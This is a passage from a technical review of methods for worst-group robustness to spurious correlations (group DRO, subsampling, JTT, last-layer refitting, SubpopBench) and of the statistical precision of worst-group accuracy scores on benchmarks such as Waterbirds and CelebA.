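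2. Multiply the group's weight $q_g$ by $e^{\eta_q \ell}$, where $\eta_q$ is a step size, and rescale all the weights to add up to 1.
3. Take a gradient step on the model's parameters, scaled by the group's weight: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta \, q_g \nabla \ell$.

Suppose $\eta_q$ is 0.1 and two groups start with equal weights. If one has a loss of 2 and the other a loss of 0.1, then after ten draws from each, the first group has 6.7 times the weight of the second. As the model improves on the first group, its loss falls and its weight grows more slowly. Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which picked only the worst group at each step, was unstable in some settings. Their own algorithm takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

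The method has an obvious weakness with large neural networks. A network that fits all its training data has a loss near zero on every group, so the maximum is near zero too, and group DRO has nothing left to improve. Sagawa and colleagues therefore also trained networks that could not fit the data perfectly, either because of a strong penalty on large weights or because training stopped early. The worst-group test accuracies were:

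| | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO | MultiNLI, ERM | MultiNLI, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained until it fits the data** | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| **Strong penalty** | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% | – | – |
| **Early stopping** | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

In the first row, group DRO is no better than ERM on CelebA and hardly better on MultiNLI. But it is 17 points better on Waterbirds, so the argument about vanishing loss can't fully explain the results. How a network reaches zero loss may also affect what it learns.

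A network under a strong penalty can't fit every training example, and the objective determines which ones it gets wrong. On Waterbirds, worst-group training accuracy was 35.7% for ERM and 97.5% for group DRO. The penalty had to be 10,000 times its usual strength for Waterbirds and 1,000 times for CelebA. A stronger penalty didn't help BERT on MultiNLI, but early stopping did.

Small groups still lose more accuracy between training and testing than large ones. For group DRO with a strong penalty on Waterbirds, accuracy fell by 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues compensate by adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of each group, where $n_g$ is its number of training examples. With the best value they found, *C* = 2, the term adds 0.27 to the loss for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to that for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The adjustment raised worst-group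 accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA.

A simpler way to use training labels is upweighting, which samples every group equally often throughout training. Sagawa and colleagues compared it with ERM and group DRO after tuning all three:

| Worst-group accuracy | ERM | Upweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Waterbirds** | 63.7 ± 1.9 | 88.0 ± 1.3 | 91.4 ± 1.1 |
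| **CelebA** | 47.8 ± 3.7 | 83.3 ± 2.8 | 88.9 ± 2.3 |
| **MultiNLI** | 66.4 ± 1.6 | 64.8 ± 1.6 | 77.7 ± 1.4 |

Upweighting achieves most of the improvement on the two image datasets but does slightly worse than ERM on MultiNLI. Equal sampling makes each entailment pair with a negation word appear about 23 times as often as in ordinary training, and Sagawa and colleagues think this overemphasised the rare group at the expense of the others. Group DRO adapts its weights to the losses, so a rare group that is already easy doesn't keep a high weight.

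Group DRO also differs in theory from training with fixed group weights. If the loss is convex in the parameters, the group DRO solution minimises the weighted loss for some fixed set of weights, but such weights may not exist for neural networks, whose losses are non-convex. Sagawa and colleagues construct an example with two data points where group DRO keeps the loss on both at 0.6 or below, but any fixed weights lead to a loss of 1.0 on one of them.

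### Simple balancing does about as well

Idrissi and colleagues questioned whether the added complexity of group DRO is worthwhile, and compared it with two simple alternatives. Reweighting groups is the upweighting just described. Subsampling groups randomly discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest, then trains by ERM on the rest. They tuned every method, including ERM, for worst-group accuracy and ran each combination of hyperparameters five times.

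| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reweighting groups** | 87.6 ± 1.6 | 84.3 ± 1.8 | 69.6 ± 1.0 | 72.0 ± 1.9 | 78.4 |
| **Subsampling groups** | 89.1 ± 1.1 | 85.6 ± 2.3 | 68.9 ± 0.8 | 71.8 ± 1.4 | 78.8 |
| **Group DRO** | 87.1 ± 3.4 | 86.9 ± 1.1 | 78.0 ± 0.7 | 69.9 ± 1.2 | 80.5 |

Group DRO has the highest mean only because of MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, it averages 81.3%, the same as reweighting and slightly less than subsampling (82.2%). The differences among the three methods were statistically significant only on MultiNLI.

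The subsampling result is remarkable because the method discards so much data. On Waterbirds, for example, it keeps only 224 of the 4,795 training images. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that either these tasks are too easy or the other methods make poor use of the data that subsampling discards. Pretraining the network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, probably also reduces the amount of training data needed.

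Subsampling was also about seven times as fast per pass through the data as group DRO. Without early stopping or a strong penalty, the mean score for subsampling fell by 1.5 points, compared with 12 for reweighting and 10.3 for group DRO. This agrees with the earlier theoretical result that a large linear model reaches the same solution whatever the weights. Reweighting can't stop such a model from memorising the minority examples, whereas removing majority examples changes the data it has to fit.

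Early stopping makes reweighting behave more like subsampling. The best reweighted model on CelebA had seen only about 44% of the majority examples when training stopped.

MultiNLI may be different because its shortcut helps on only a small part of the data, so the model has to learn other features anyway. Balancing the groups by subsampling removes the correlation but also discards over 95% of the training pairs. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that the lost data cancels out the benefit, whereas group DRO can correct a mild shortcut without discarding so much data.

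### Just Train Twice

Liu and colleagues designed Just Train Twice (JTT) for data without group labels in the training set. It uses an ERM model's mistakes to find examples that deserve more weight:

1. Train a model by ERM for a limited number of epochs (passes through the data).
2. List the training examples that it misclassifies.
3. Train a second model on the same data, but with each listed example repeated several times.

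The first model has to misclassify some training examples, because a model that had memorised the data would leave the list of errors empty. Validation data with group labels determines how long to train the first model and how many times to repeat the examples it misclassified when training the second.

Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, calculate how well such a list should identify the minority groups. Let ρ be the share of majority examples. Suppose that the first model predicts the label that usually goes with the spurious attribute, except for a small share ε of examples. It then misclassifies a share 1 − ε of minority examples and a share ε of majority examples, so by Bayes' theorem:

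$$P(\text{minority} \mid \text{misclassified}) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}{\varepsilon\rho + (1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

When ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, minority examples make up about 72% of the mistakes but only 5% of the data.

The real list for Waterbirds is less pure. Liu and colleagues report that it contains 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but these make up only 19.1% of the list. Their figures imply that about 27% of the list is landbirds on water and over half is waterbirds on water, a majority group. The formula leaves out class imbalance. Waterbirds are the rarer class, so the first model often misclassifies them even on their usual background.

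These majority examples help. When Liu and colleagues removed the waterbirds on water from the list, JTT's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. When they instead replaced every example on the list with a random one from the same group, it fell only to 86.0%. So JTT depends more on the mixture of groups in the list than on the particular images the first model got wrong, and it works partly by giving more weight to the rare class.

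Keeping the list fixed for a long time also helps. Updating it every 20 epochs with the second model's mistakes reduced worst-group accuracy to 72.1%, while updating it every 50 epochs gave 88.6%. This may explain why a related method, CVaR DRO, reached only 75.9%. At each step, CVaR DRO trains on the examples with the highest current loss, so its emphasis keeps shifting between groups.

If JTT works partly by balancing the classes, then balancing the classes directly might do as well. Idrissi and colleagues tested this by sampling each class equally often, which requires no group labels in training:

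| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ERM**, Liu and colleagues | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 57.4 |
| **JTT**, Liu and colleagues | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| **ERM**, Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5 ± 1.0 | 79.7 ± 3.7 | 67.6 ± 1.2 | 61.3 ± 2.0 |
| **JTT**, Idrissi and colleagues | 85.6 ± 0.2 | 75.6 ± 7.7 | 67.5 ± 1.9 | 67.8 ± 1.6 |
| **Reweighting classes**, Idrissi and colleagues | 86.1 ± 0.7 | 82.9 ± 2.2 | 68.0 ± 1.9 | 67.5 ± 0.6 |

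In the first two rows, JTT is far better than ERM. In the last three, it is clearly better only on CivilComments, where reweighting the classes does equally well. Both teams tuned ERM for worst-group accuracy, so their ERM scores probably differ because of the range of hyperparameters they tried or other details of training. JTT's advantage over a well-tuned ERM model is therefore doubtful on the other three datasets.

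JTT depends heavily on group labels in the validation data. When Liu and colleagues chose its hyperparameters by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA. But JTT doesn't need many labels. On Waterbirds, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.9% with 119 validation images and 76.0% with half as many.

### Refitting the last layer

If group labels exist for validation data, it seems wasteful to use them only for choosing hyperparameters. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, make this argument for deep feature reweighting (DFR), which works as follows:

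1. Train a network by ERM on the training data.
2. Discard its last layer, which turns the network's internal features into a prediction, and freeze the rest.
3. Take equally many validation examples from each group.
4. Fit a new last layer to them, with a penalty that drives the weights of unhelpful features to zero.

The method repeats the last two steps with ten random selections and averages the resulting weights. On Waterbirds, each selection has 133 images per group. Fitting the layer takes minutes at most because it is only a logistic regression.

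Worst-group accuracy for DFR and Group DRO was 92.9% and 91.4% on Waterbirds, 88.3% and 88.9% on CelebA, 74.7% and 77.7% on MultiNLI, and 70.1% and 69.9% on CivilComments. Group DRO needs group labels for the whole training set. DFR uses fewer labels, but on Waterbirds it has more labelled examples of the rarest group to learn from, because the validation set has 133 waterbirds on land and the training set has only 56.

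Validation images also help because the network has not trained on them. In *ProME*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) refitted the last layer of the same networks on balanced data from either the training or the validation set. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 73.8% with training data and 92.5% with validation data. On CelebA it was 87.6% and 89.4%, even though the training set has far more blond men than the validation set. Networks have usually memorised some of their training examples, so the features of those examples can make the groups look easier to classify than they are.

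DFR's success implies that ERM had already learned to recognise birds. If the features contained only the background, no new last layer could have used them to tell a waterbird from a landbird on the same background. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this more directly with their own versions of Waterbirds. They trained networks by ERM and tested them both on ordinary images and on birds against plain grey:

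| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary images | Worst-group accuracy, birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| **50% correlation** | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| **95% correlation** | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| **100% correlation** | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| **Birds on grey** | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network that had never seen a minority example classified birds on grey almost as well as the network trained on them. It could recognise the birds, but in ordinary images the background overrode that evidence. The network in the last row, trained on plain grey, had no chance to learn the shortcut, yet its worst-group accuracy on ordinary images was only 75.2%. A low score therefore doesn't prove that a network learned the shortcut, because unfamiliar backgrounds can apparently confuse it too.

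These scores also suggest that the rough standard used earlier, 85.6% on birds without backgrounds, is too low, because DFR exceeded it by 7 points on ordinary Waterbirds.

The networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, which may be where they learned to recognise birds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained small networks from scratch on images whose top half showed a 0 or a 1, the spurious attribute, and whose bottom half showed a harder object that determined the label. When the digit and the label were 100% correlated, the networks relied entirely on the digit and had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. A new last layer could still predict the label well if the harder object was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a car or truck. At 99% correlation, a new last layer worked for cars and trucks too.

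The last layer is often the main problem, but not always. Another experiment used images whose shape suggests one object and whose surface texture suggests another. A standard ImageNet network classified 21.4% of them by shape. Refitting its last layer on images without the usual textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%. Most of the latter increase therefore required different features. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that networks can discard important attributes before the last layer. Their method fits the new classifier to selected features from all the layers, and they report significantly better worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

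### Training without group labels

SubpopBench, the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, tests 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. It has three settings, one without group labels and two with them. For each algorithm and dataset, Yang and colleagues tried 16 random combinations of hyperparameters, selected the best on validation data and repeated it with three random seeds. They trained over 10,000 models.

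In the setting without group labels, methods that need groups use the classes instead. Group DRO, for example, minimises the loss of the worst class. These are some of the worst-group accuracies:

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | CheXpert | Mean of 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ERM** | 69.1 ± 4.7 | 57.6 ± 0.8 | 82.1 ± 0.8 | 41.7 ± 3.4 | 59.9 |
| **JTT** | 71.2 ± 0.5 | 48.3 ± 1.5 | 82.6 ± 0.4 | 60.4 ± 4.8 | 60.1 |
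| **Resampling classes** | 70.0 ± 1.0 | 74.1 ± 2.2 | 81.0 ± 1.7 | 74.3 ± 0.4 | 64.3 |
| **Group DRO on classes** | 73.1 ± 0.4 | 68.3 ± 0.9 | 83.1 ± 0.7 | 74.7 ± 0.3 | 64.5 |
| **Classifier retraining (CRT)** | 76.3 ± 0.8 | 69.6 ± 0.7 | 83.1 ± 0.0 | 74.6 ± 0.4 | 66.1 |
| **DFR on classes** | 89.0 ± 0.2 | 73.7 ± 0.8 | 81.4 ± 0.1 | 75.8 ± 0.3 | 66.2 |

MetaShift contains photographs of cats and dogs, and CheXpert contains chest X-rays. CRT resembles DFR but refits the last layer on training data with balanced classes.

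JTT loses almost all of its advantage in this setting, while the two methods that refit the last layer do best on average. DFR scores 89.0% on Waterbirds, which is surprisingly high for a method without group labels. This is probably because the validation set splits each class evenly between backgrounds, so selecting equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds also balances the groups. On CelebA, which has no such split, DFR scores 73.7%, compared with 88.3% when it has group labels.

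Yang and colleagues then separated the two parts of the network. They trained the feature extractor and the last layer in either the ordinary way or with balanced data, and grouped the datasets by their main type of shift. The table shows the change in worst-group accuracy compared with ERM, in percentage points:

| Main type of shift | Balanced training of the features | Balanced training of the classifier |
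|---|---|---|
| **Spurious correlation** | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| **Class imbalance** | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| **Attribute imbalance** | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| **Attribute generalisation** | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Rebalancing the classifier helps with the first two types of shift and does nothing for the others. This is expected for attribute generalisation, since reweighting the training data cannot supply an attribute that is absent from it. Yang and colleagues conclude from the third row that ERM's features are not good enough for every kind of shift. They may be right, but a gain of 1.1 points is weak evidence.

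Much of the 8.1-point gain for spurious correlation may come from correcting class imbalance. Without group labels, balancing means balancing the classes, which doesn't directly break the link between a label and an attribute. Waterbirds, CelebA and CXRMultisite have imbalanced classes as well as a spurious correlation. On MetaShift, the only dataset that Yang and colleagues list under spurious correlation alone, CRT is only 1.0 point better than ERM and DFR is 0.7 points worse.

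### Choosing a model without group labels

Different stopping times and hyperparameters produce many possible models. Choosing among them by average accuracy can undo the benefit of a good method. In the experiments of Idrissi and colleagues, choosing this way reduced mean worst-group accuracy by between 10.4 points (for subsampling groups) and 24.4 points (for subsampling classes), more than most of the differences between methods.

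Yang and colleagues looked for a better rule that doesn't require group labels. On six datasets, they compared the stopping point chosen by each rule with that of an oracle, which picks the model with the highest worst-group accuracy on the test data. The average costs, in percentage points of worst-group accuracy, were:

| Select the model with the highest | CelebA | CheXpert | MetaShift | Mean of six datasets |
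|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Worst-class accuracy** | 5.0 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| **Mean of the class accuracies** | 4.4 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| **AUC** | 12.2 | 10.4 | 3.2 | 8.4 |
| **Overall accuracy** | 18.6 | 30.9 | 1.9 | 15.0 |

Worst-class accuracy works well because the worst group often belongs to the class the model predicts least accurately. Overall accuracy gives little weight to a rare class, so using it instead lowers worst-group accuracy most on CheXpert, where the classes are very uneven. The drop is only 1.9 points on MetaShift, where the classes are more balanced.

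The rule is less reliable when the worst group is a small part of its class, as blond men are in CelebA. A classifier that recognised 95% of blond women and 45% of blond men would have an accuracy of about 92% on the blond class, which would hardly reflect its failure on men. This fits the table, where selecting by worst-class accuracy lowers worst-group accuracy most on CelebA. If the Waterbirds validation data had the same group proportions as the training data, a classifier that used only the background would be even harder to detect, because its accuracy would be 95% on both classes.

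### Methods from 2026

Several recent methods refit the last layer and add a new way of finding or creating minority examples. One of these, ProME by Wang and colleagues, uses validation labels for fitting. It first trains a network by ERM and measures how much closer each example's features are to its own class's average than to the other class's. It splits the training data at the median of this measure, because examples that contradict the shortcut should mostly fall in the lower half. It then continues training with a penalty on differences between the halves. Finally, it refits the last layer of networks saved at several points in training, using balanced validation data, and keeps the network with the highest worst-group validation accuracy.

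ProME's worst-group accuracy was 93.1% on Waterbirds, 89.3% on CelebA and 78.7% on CivilComments. The first two scores are close to DFR's, but the third is 8.6 points higher. Wang and colleagues took the scores for other methods from earlier papers, so differences in training may account for some of the gap.

Controlled experiments on Waterbirds suggest that most of the improvement in worst-group accuracy comes from the refit. The experiments compared four versions of the first stage, including one without the penalty and one that used a fixed reference network to divide the data. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 69.0% to 81.2% before refitting and from 90.3% to 91.6% afterwards. The standard version had the lowest accuracy after refitting, but the difference was well within the variation between runs. Comparing several networks after refitting seems more useful. On CelebA, it raised worst-group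 accuracy from 86.9% with a single network to between 89.3% and 89.9%.

*SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) needs no group labels. It uses CLIP to cluster the images within each class, on the assumption that images with the same background or other striking feature will end up together. It then adapts an image generator to produce new examples of each cluster. SAGE doubles the training set with generated images, most of them from rare clusters, and trains by ERM. It then refits the last layer on a second generated set, in which similar clusters are merged and each merged cluster has the same number of images.

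SAGE reached 89.5% on Waterbirds and 85.7% on CelebA. As with ProME, most of the gain came from refitting. On CelebA, the extra training images raised ERM's score from 44.6% to 49.8%, and the refit added another 36 points. Refitting on generated images also worked better on CelebA than refitting on real validation images (up to 82.6% against 62.8%), but Luo and colleagues left out DFR's repeated sampling and its penalty. Kirichenko and colleagues reached 88.3% with both. SAGE also relies on outside information, because CLIP and the image generator were trained on very large collections of captioned images.

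Garg and colleagues developed neural classification trees, another method that doesn't use group labels. The network starts with one output for each class, then splits each output into an "easy" one for training examples it classified correctly and a "hard" one for the rest. After further training, it can split the outputs again. The hard outputs largely match the minority groups. On Waterbirds, the hard landbird output received 82.2% of the landbirds on water, and the hard waterbird output received 74.4% of the waterbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA. Unlike the other methods, the trees also indicate whether a new image resembles the easy or the hard examples of its class.

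The next table compares simple rebalancing with more complex methods in each tier. It adds *Correct-N-Contrast*, which uses an ERM model to find likely minority examples and then trains a network to give images of the same class similar features. It also adds automatic feature reweighting (AFR), which refits the last layer on held-out training images, giving more weight to those with high loss. The ± figures are standard deviations, mostly over three to five training runs.

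| Tier | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training labels** | Subsampling groups | 89.1 ± 1.1 | 85.6 ± 2.3 |
| | Group DRO | 87.1 ± 3.4 | 86.9 ± 1.1 |
| **Validation labels for fitting** | DFR | 92.9 ± 0.2 | 88.3 ± 1.1 |
| | ProME (2026) | 93.1 ± 0.3 | 89.3 ± 0.5 |
| **Validation labels for selection** | Reweighting classes | 86.1 ± 0.7 | 82.9 ± 2.2 |
| | *Correct-N-Contrast* | 88.5 ± 0.3 | 88.8 ± 0.9 |
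| | AFR | 90.4 ± 1.1 | 82.0 ± 0.5 |
| **No labels** | DFR on classes | 89.0 ± 0.2 | 73.7 ± 0.8 |
| | SAGE (2026) | 89.5 ± 0.1 | 85.7 ± 0.3 |
| | Neural classification trees (2026) | 88.0 ± 0.9 | 86.1 ± 0.9 |

In the two tiers that use group labels to fit a model, the more complex methods do not beat the simpler ones by more than the spread between runs. When validation labels are used only for selection, *Correct-N-Contrast* leads by more than that spread on both datasets, and AFR does on one. The largest gain is on CelebA without any group labels, where the two new methods score about 12 points higher than DFR on classes and match subsampling that uses group labels for the full training set.

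This last gain is too large to be chance variation between a few training runs, but it isn't entirely new. XRM, an earlier method that infers groups and then applies group DRO, has reported accuracies of 88.1% on Waterbirds and 89.1% on CelebA without group labels. ExMap, by Chakraborty and colleagues, has 92.5% and 84.4%. The comparison in *SAGE* includes neither method.

In any tier, a gain of a few points over another paper's result means little, because scores for the same method vary by about that much. Published scores for group DRO on Waterbirds range from 87.1% to 91.4%, and the 2025 experiments by Liu, Liu and colleagues measured 89.7% for DFR, compared with 92.9% elsewhere. Group DRO's lead of more than 8 points over simple balancing on MultiNLI is better established, because Idrissi and colleagues ran all the methods themselves. None of the three papers from 2026 tests its method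 on MultiNLI.

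## How precise is a worst-group score?

A worst-group score is computed from the test examples of one group, which are often few. Waterbirds has 5,794 test images, but only 642 show waterbirds on land, usually the worst group for ERM. CelebA has 19,962 test photographs, of which 180 show blond men, so classifying one more of them correctly raises the accuracy on that group by almost 0.6 percentage points.

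### Sampling error

Suppose a classifier's true accuracy on a group is *p*, and the test set has *n* independent examples from that group. The measured accuracy then has this standard error:

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

About 95% of measurements fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy. The table calls this distance the margin and uses accuracies typical of good methods:

| Group | Examples | Accuracy | Standard error | 95% margin |
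|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Waterbirds on land**, test | 642 | 90% | 1.2 points | 2.3 points |
| **Waterbirds on land**, validation | 133 | 90% | 2.6 points | 5.1 points |
| **Blond men**, test | 180 | 88% | 2.4 points | 4.7 points |
| **Blond men**, validation | 182 | 88% | 2.4 points | 4.7 points |

Reducing the first margin to 1 point would take about 3,500 test images of waterbirds on land, which is more than all the waterbirds in the dataset.

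Sagawa and colleagues report standard errors of this kind. Their figures for group DRO, 91.4 ± 1.1 on Waterbirds and 88.9 ± 2.3 on CelebA, match the formula with 642 and 180 examples respectively. In most other papers, the number after ± describes the variation between training runs instead.

Many gaps between published methods are smaller than these margins. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* lists ten methods. On Waterbirds, the five that train with group labels have worst-group accuracies of 89.2% to 90.8%. On CelebA, the best seven of the ten range from 88.8% to 91.0%, a difference of four photographs. All seven clearly improve on ERM, which scores 47.7%, but their order could easily change with a different sample of 180 blond men.

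The margins overstate the uncertainty about how the methods rank, because all the methods share a test set. If seven equally good methods were each tested on a separate sample of 180 blond men, their scores would span about 6 points by chance alone. The actual range is 2.2 points, probably because the same photographs are difficult for every method. Comparing the methods image by image can therefore detect smaller differences than the margins suggest, but it requires the individual predictions, which a table of scores does not contain.

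### Why the minimum tends to be too low

The accuracy measured for any one group is about as likely to be too high as too low. But the lowest of several measured accuracies is more likely to come from a group whose test examples happened to be unusually hard, so on average it is below the true worst-group accuracy.

With two groups, the size of this bias is easy to derive. The smaller of two numbers *a* and *b* is their mean minus half the distance between them:

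$$\min(a,b) = \frac{a+b}{2} - \frac{|a-b|}{2}$$

Suppose two groups have measured accuracies *a* and *b*, with the same true accuracy and the same standard error *s*. The worst-group score is the mean of *a* and *b* minus half the distance |*a* − *b*|. The mean is right on average, but the distance averages about 1.13*s* for normally distributed errors, so the expected score is 0.56*s* too low. This bias grows to 1.03*s* for four groups and 1.77*s* for 16. For example, a classifier with a true accuracy of 90% on each of four groups would have an average worst-group score of 88.8% if each group had 642 test images.

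The bias is largest when the groups have similar accuracy. If one group is at 60% and the next at 78%, sampling error will hardly ever change which is lower, so the minimum is the measured accuracy of the first group and has almost no bias. ERM often leaves a gap like this, while a successful robust method brings the groups close together. Comparisons with ERM may therefore slightly understate how much such a method helps.

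### When the worst group keeps changing

*Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* illustrates this bias well, although it measures coverage instead of accuracy. Its classifiers return a prediction set, which may contain one label, both labels or occasionally none. Coverage is how often the set contains the true label. A label enters the set if its score passes a threshold, which the researchers choose on separate calibration data to reach a target coverage of 90%.

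With one threshold for all groups, a last layer trained by ERM on CLIP features covered 89% of all Waterbirds test images but only 51% of the worst group. Using a separate threshold for each group raised worst-group coverage to 85% without changing the model.

With separate thresholds, no group was the worst in more than 41% of evaluations. If the four groups had been equally likely to be the worst, each would have been the worst in about 25% of them.

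By then, the lowest group coverage mostly reflected chance. The mean coverage across groups was 90.2%, as intended, but the average minimum was 86.6% on Waterbirds. In a simulation with the same group sizes, a procedure that was exactly right for every group had a similar average minimum of 87.0%. Before the experiments, the researchers had required the minimum to be at least 88% for every training method, a standard that even a perfect procedure would usually have missed on Waterbirds.

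The worst group can also change when the metric is accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues used group DRO with an adjustment for group size on Waterbirds. When they set the strength of the adjustment to *C* = 2, all four groups had similar accuracies. At *C* = 4, the small groups did better, but large ones such as landbirds on land did worse.

A significance test can help to decide whether a classifier is really less accurate on a small group than on another. *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues, 2025) proposes calculating how often a group of the same size would score as low as observed if its true accuracy equalled that of a reference group. Suppose a classifier is right for 92% of blond women and 90% of 180 blond men. If its true accuracy on the men were also 92%, it would score 90% or lower about one time in five, so the difference is weak evidence that it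 is worse for men. The test is valid only if the tester chose the group before seeing the scores. If the tester instead picks the lowest-scoring of 16 equally accurate groups, the chance that it looks significantly worse at the 5% level is about 56%.

### What happens with more groups

*Stylized Meta-Album* examines how the number of groups affects the score. Each of its 12 datasets combines 20 classes with 20 styles, and an experiment uses *K* classes and *K* styles, which makes *K*² groups. In the training set, each class appears mainly in one style, and only 5%, 10% or 20% of the images from the other combinations are kept. The validation and test sets are balanced.

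The paper models the group accuracies as independent random numbers with standard deviation σ and gives their expected minimum as $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln K^2}$ below the mean. This formula is an approximation for very large numbers of groups, and for small numbers it exaggerates the bias. The table compares it with the more accurate values for normally distributed errors:

| Groups | Expected shortfall of the minimum | Large-number formula |
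|---|---|---|
| **4** (*K* = 2) | 1.0σ | 1.7σ |
| **16** (*K* = 4) | 1.8σ | 2.4σ |
| **64** (*K* = 8) | 2.3σ | 2.9σ |
| **400** (*K* = 20) | 3.0σ | 3.5σ |

The shortfall grows slowly in both columns. Going from 4 to 400 groups only triples it. In practice σ often grows too, because splitting a test set into more groups leaves fewer examples in each. Real groups also differ in difficulty, so a low minimum is not always a statistical artefact.

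On the texture and aircraft datasets, worst-group accuracy fell to nearly zero as *K* increased, while overall accuracy stayed relatively high. Most methods then became hard to tell apart. With 144 groups, neither JTT nor simple class balancing significantly outperformed ERM on any of the experiment's eight datasets. *Stylized Meta-Album* suggests that seeing more styles makes ERM less dependent on any one of them. This is plausible, but a noisy minimum near zero would also hide real differences between methods, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

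### Choosing a model by a noisy score

Selecting the best of many models has the opposite effect. If 50 models are equally good, the one with the highest validation score was probably lucky. If their errors were independent, its score would be 2.25 standard errors too high on average. On the 133 validation images of waterbirds on land, that is almost 6 percentage points for models with a true accuracy of 90%. The real inflation is smaller, because the models are all scored on the same images and tend to make similar mistakes.

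The number of candidates is easy to underestimate. Sagawa and colleagues searched over penalty strengths and group adjustments, and also picked the best epoch of each run, so every epoch was another chance for a lucky validation score. This didn't inflate their test scores, because they chose the models on validation data, but picking the epoch or the hyperparameters by test accuracy would. Something similar happens when many teams use the same test set for years and the highest score gets the most attention.

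Even with a clean test set, a small validation group makes model selection unreliable. Suppose two models have true accuracies of 90% and 88% on waterbirds on land. If their errors are independent, the worse model would score higher on 133 validation images about 30% of the time. With 642 images, this would happen about 13% of the time.

*Stylized Meta-Album* tested whether a steadier criterion leads to better choices. For each dataset, the researchers drew ten selections of classes and styles and tuned one method, subsampling groups, in three ways. They chose hyperparameters by overall accuracy, by worst-group accuracy or by the mean accuracy of the three worst groups, and then trained with five seeds. The final measure was always worst-group accuracy on the test set. With 64 groups, the results were:

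| Dataset | Chosen by overall accuracy | Chosen by worst group | Chosen by three worst groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Birds** | 85.3% | 84.2% | 94.2% |
| **Plants** | 64.3% | 59.5% | 66.9% |
| **Satellite images** | 56.9% | 55.5% | 59.1% |
| **Dogs** | 31.2% | 34.9% | 34.3% |
| **Aircraft** | 19.8% | 21.5% | 22.7% |
| **Textures** | 5.4% | 4.3% | 6.6% |
| **Mean** | 43.8% | 43.3% | 47.3% |

With 64 groups, the three-group criterion beat the worst-group criterion on five of the six datasets. The advantage is clear for birds and plants but less than two standard errors for the other three. With 16 groups, it did better on three datasets and worse on three. *Stylized Meta-Album* recommends the three-group criterion for 16 or more groups, but these results support it convincingly only for 64.

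One reason for the improvement may be the search algorithm, which uses earlier scores to choose the next hyperparameters. If most scores are zero or mostly noise, they are little help in that choice. Averaging three groups reduces the noise but removes little of the bias. For 64 equally good groups, the mean of the three lowest measured accuracies is about 2.0 standard errors too low, compared with 2.3 for the single lowest.

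In *Stylized Meta-Album*, choosing models by overall accuracy beat choosing them by worst-group accuracy on four of the six datasets. Its validation data is balanced, so overall accuracy gives every group equal weight. An average dominated by majority groups would probably be a much worse guide. This may explain why choosing by average accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by more than 10 points in the experiments of Idrissi and colleagues.

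### Variation between training runs

Two networks trained in the same way will differ if they use different random seeds, because the seed determines the order of the examples and any random initial weights. The standard deviation between runs does not measure sampling error, because every run uses the same test images. If the 180 blond men in the test set happen to be unusually easy to classify, they will tend to raise the group's score in every run.

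A rough estimate of the total uncertainty adds the two sources. Let $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ be the standard deviation between runs, *R* the number of runs and *s* the standard error from the test sample. The standard error of the mean score is then about:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{R} + s^2}$$

More runs reduce the first term but not the second. The published score for group DRO on Waterbirds in the comparison of ten methods is 90.6 ± 0.2 over three runs. The sampling error is about 1.2 points, so the 95% margin is about 2.3 points despite the small spread between runs. For JTT on CelebA, Idrissi and colleagues report 75.6 ± 7.7 over five runs. Variation between runs and sampling error each contribute a standard error of a little over 3 points, which makes the 95% margin about 9 points.

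The variation between seeds can be zero. The coverage study fitted last layers to fixed features, and ERM always found the same solution, so every seed had exactly the same worst-group accuracy. Other methods varied by up to 2.7 points. For coverage with separate thresholds, the standard deviation was 0.1 to 0.6 points between seeds and 1.1 to 3.6 points between random splits of the data. Seeds matter more when training changes the whole network. When the study fine-tuned a ResNet-50 by ERM on Waterbirds, worst-group coverage with a shared threshold had a standard deviation of 4.8 points between seeds.

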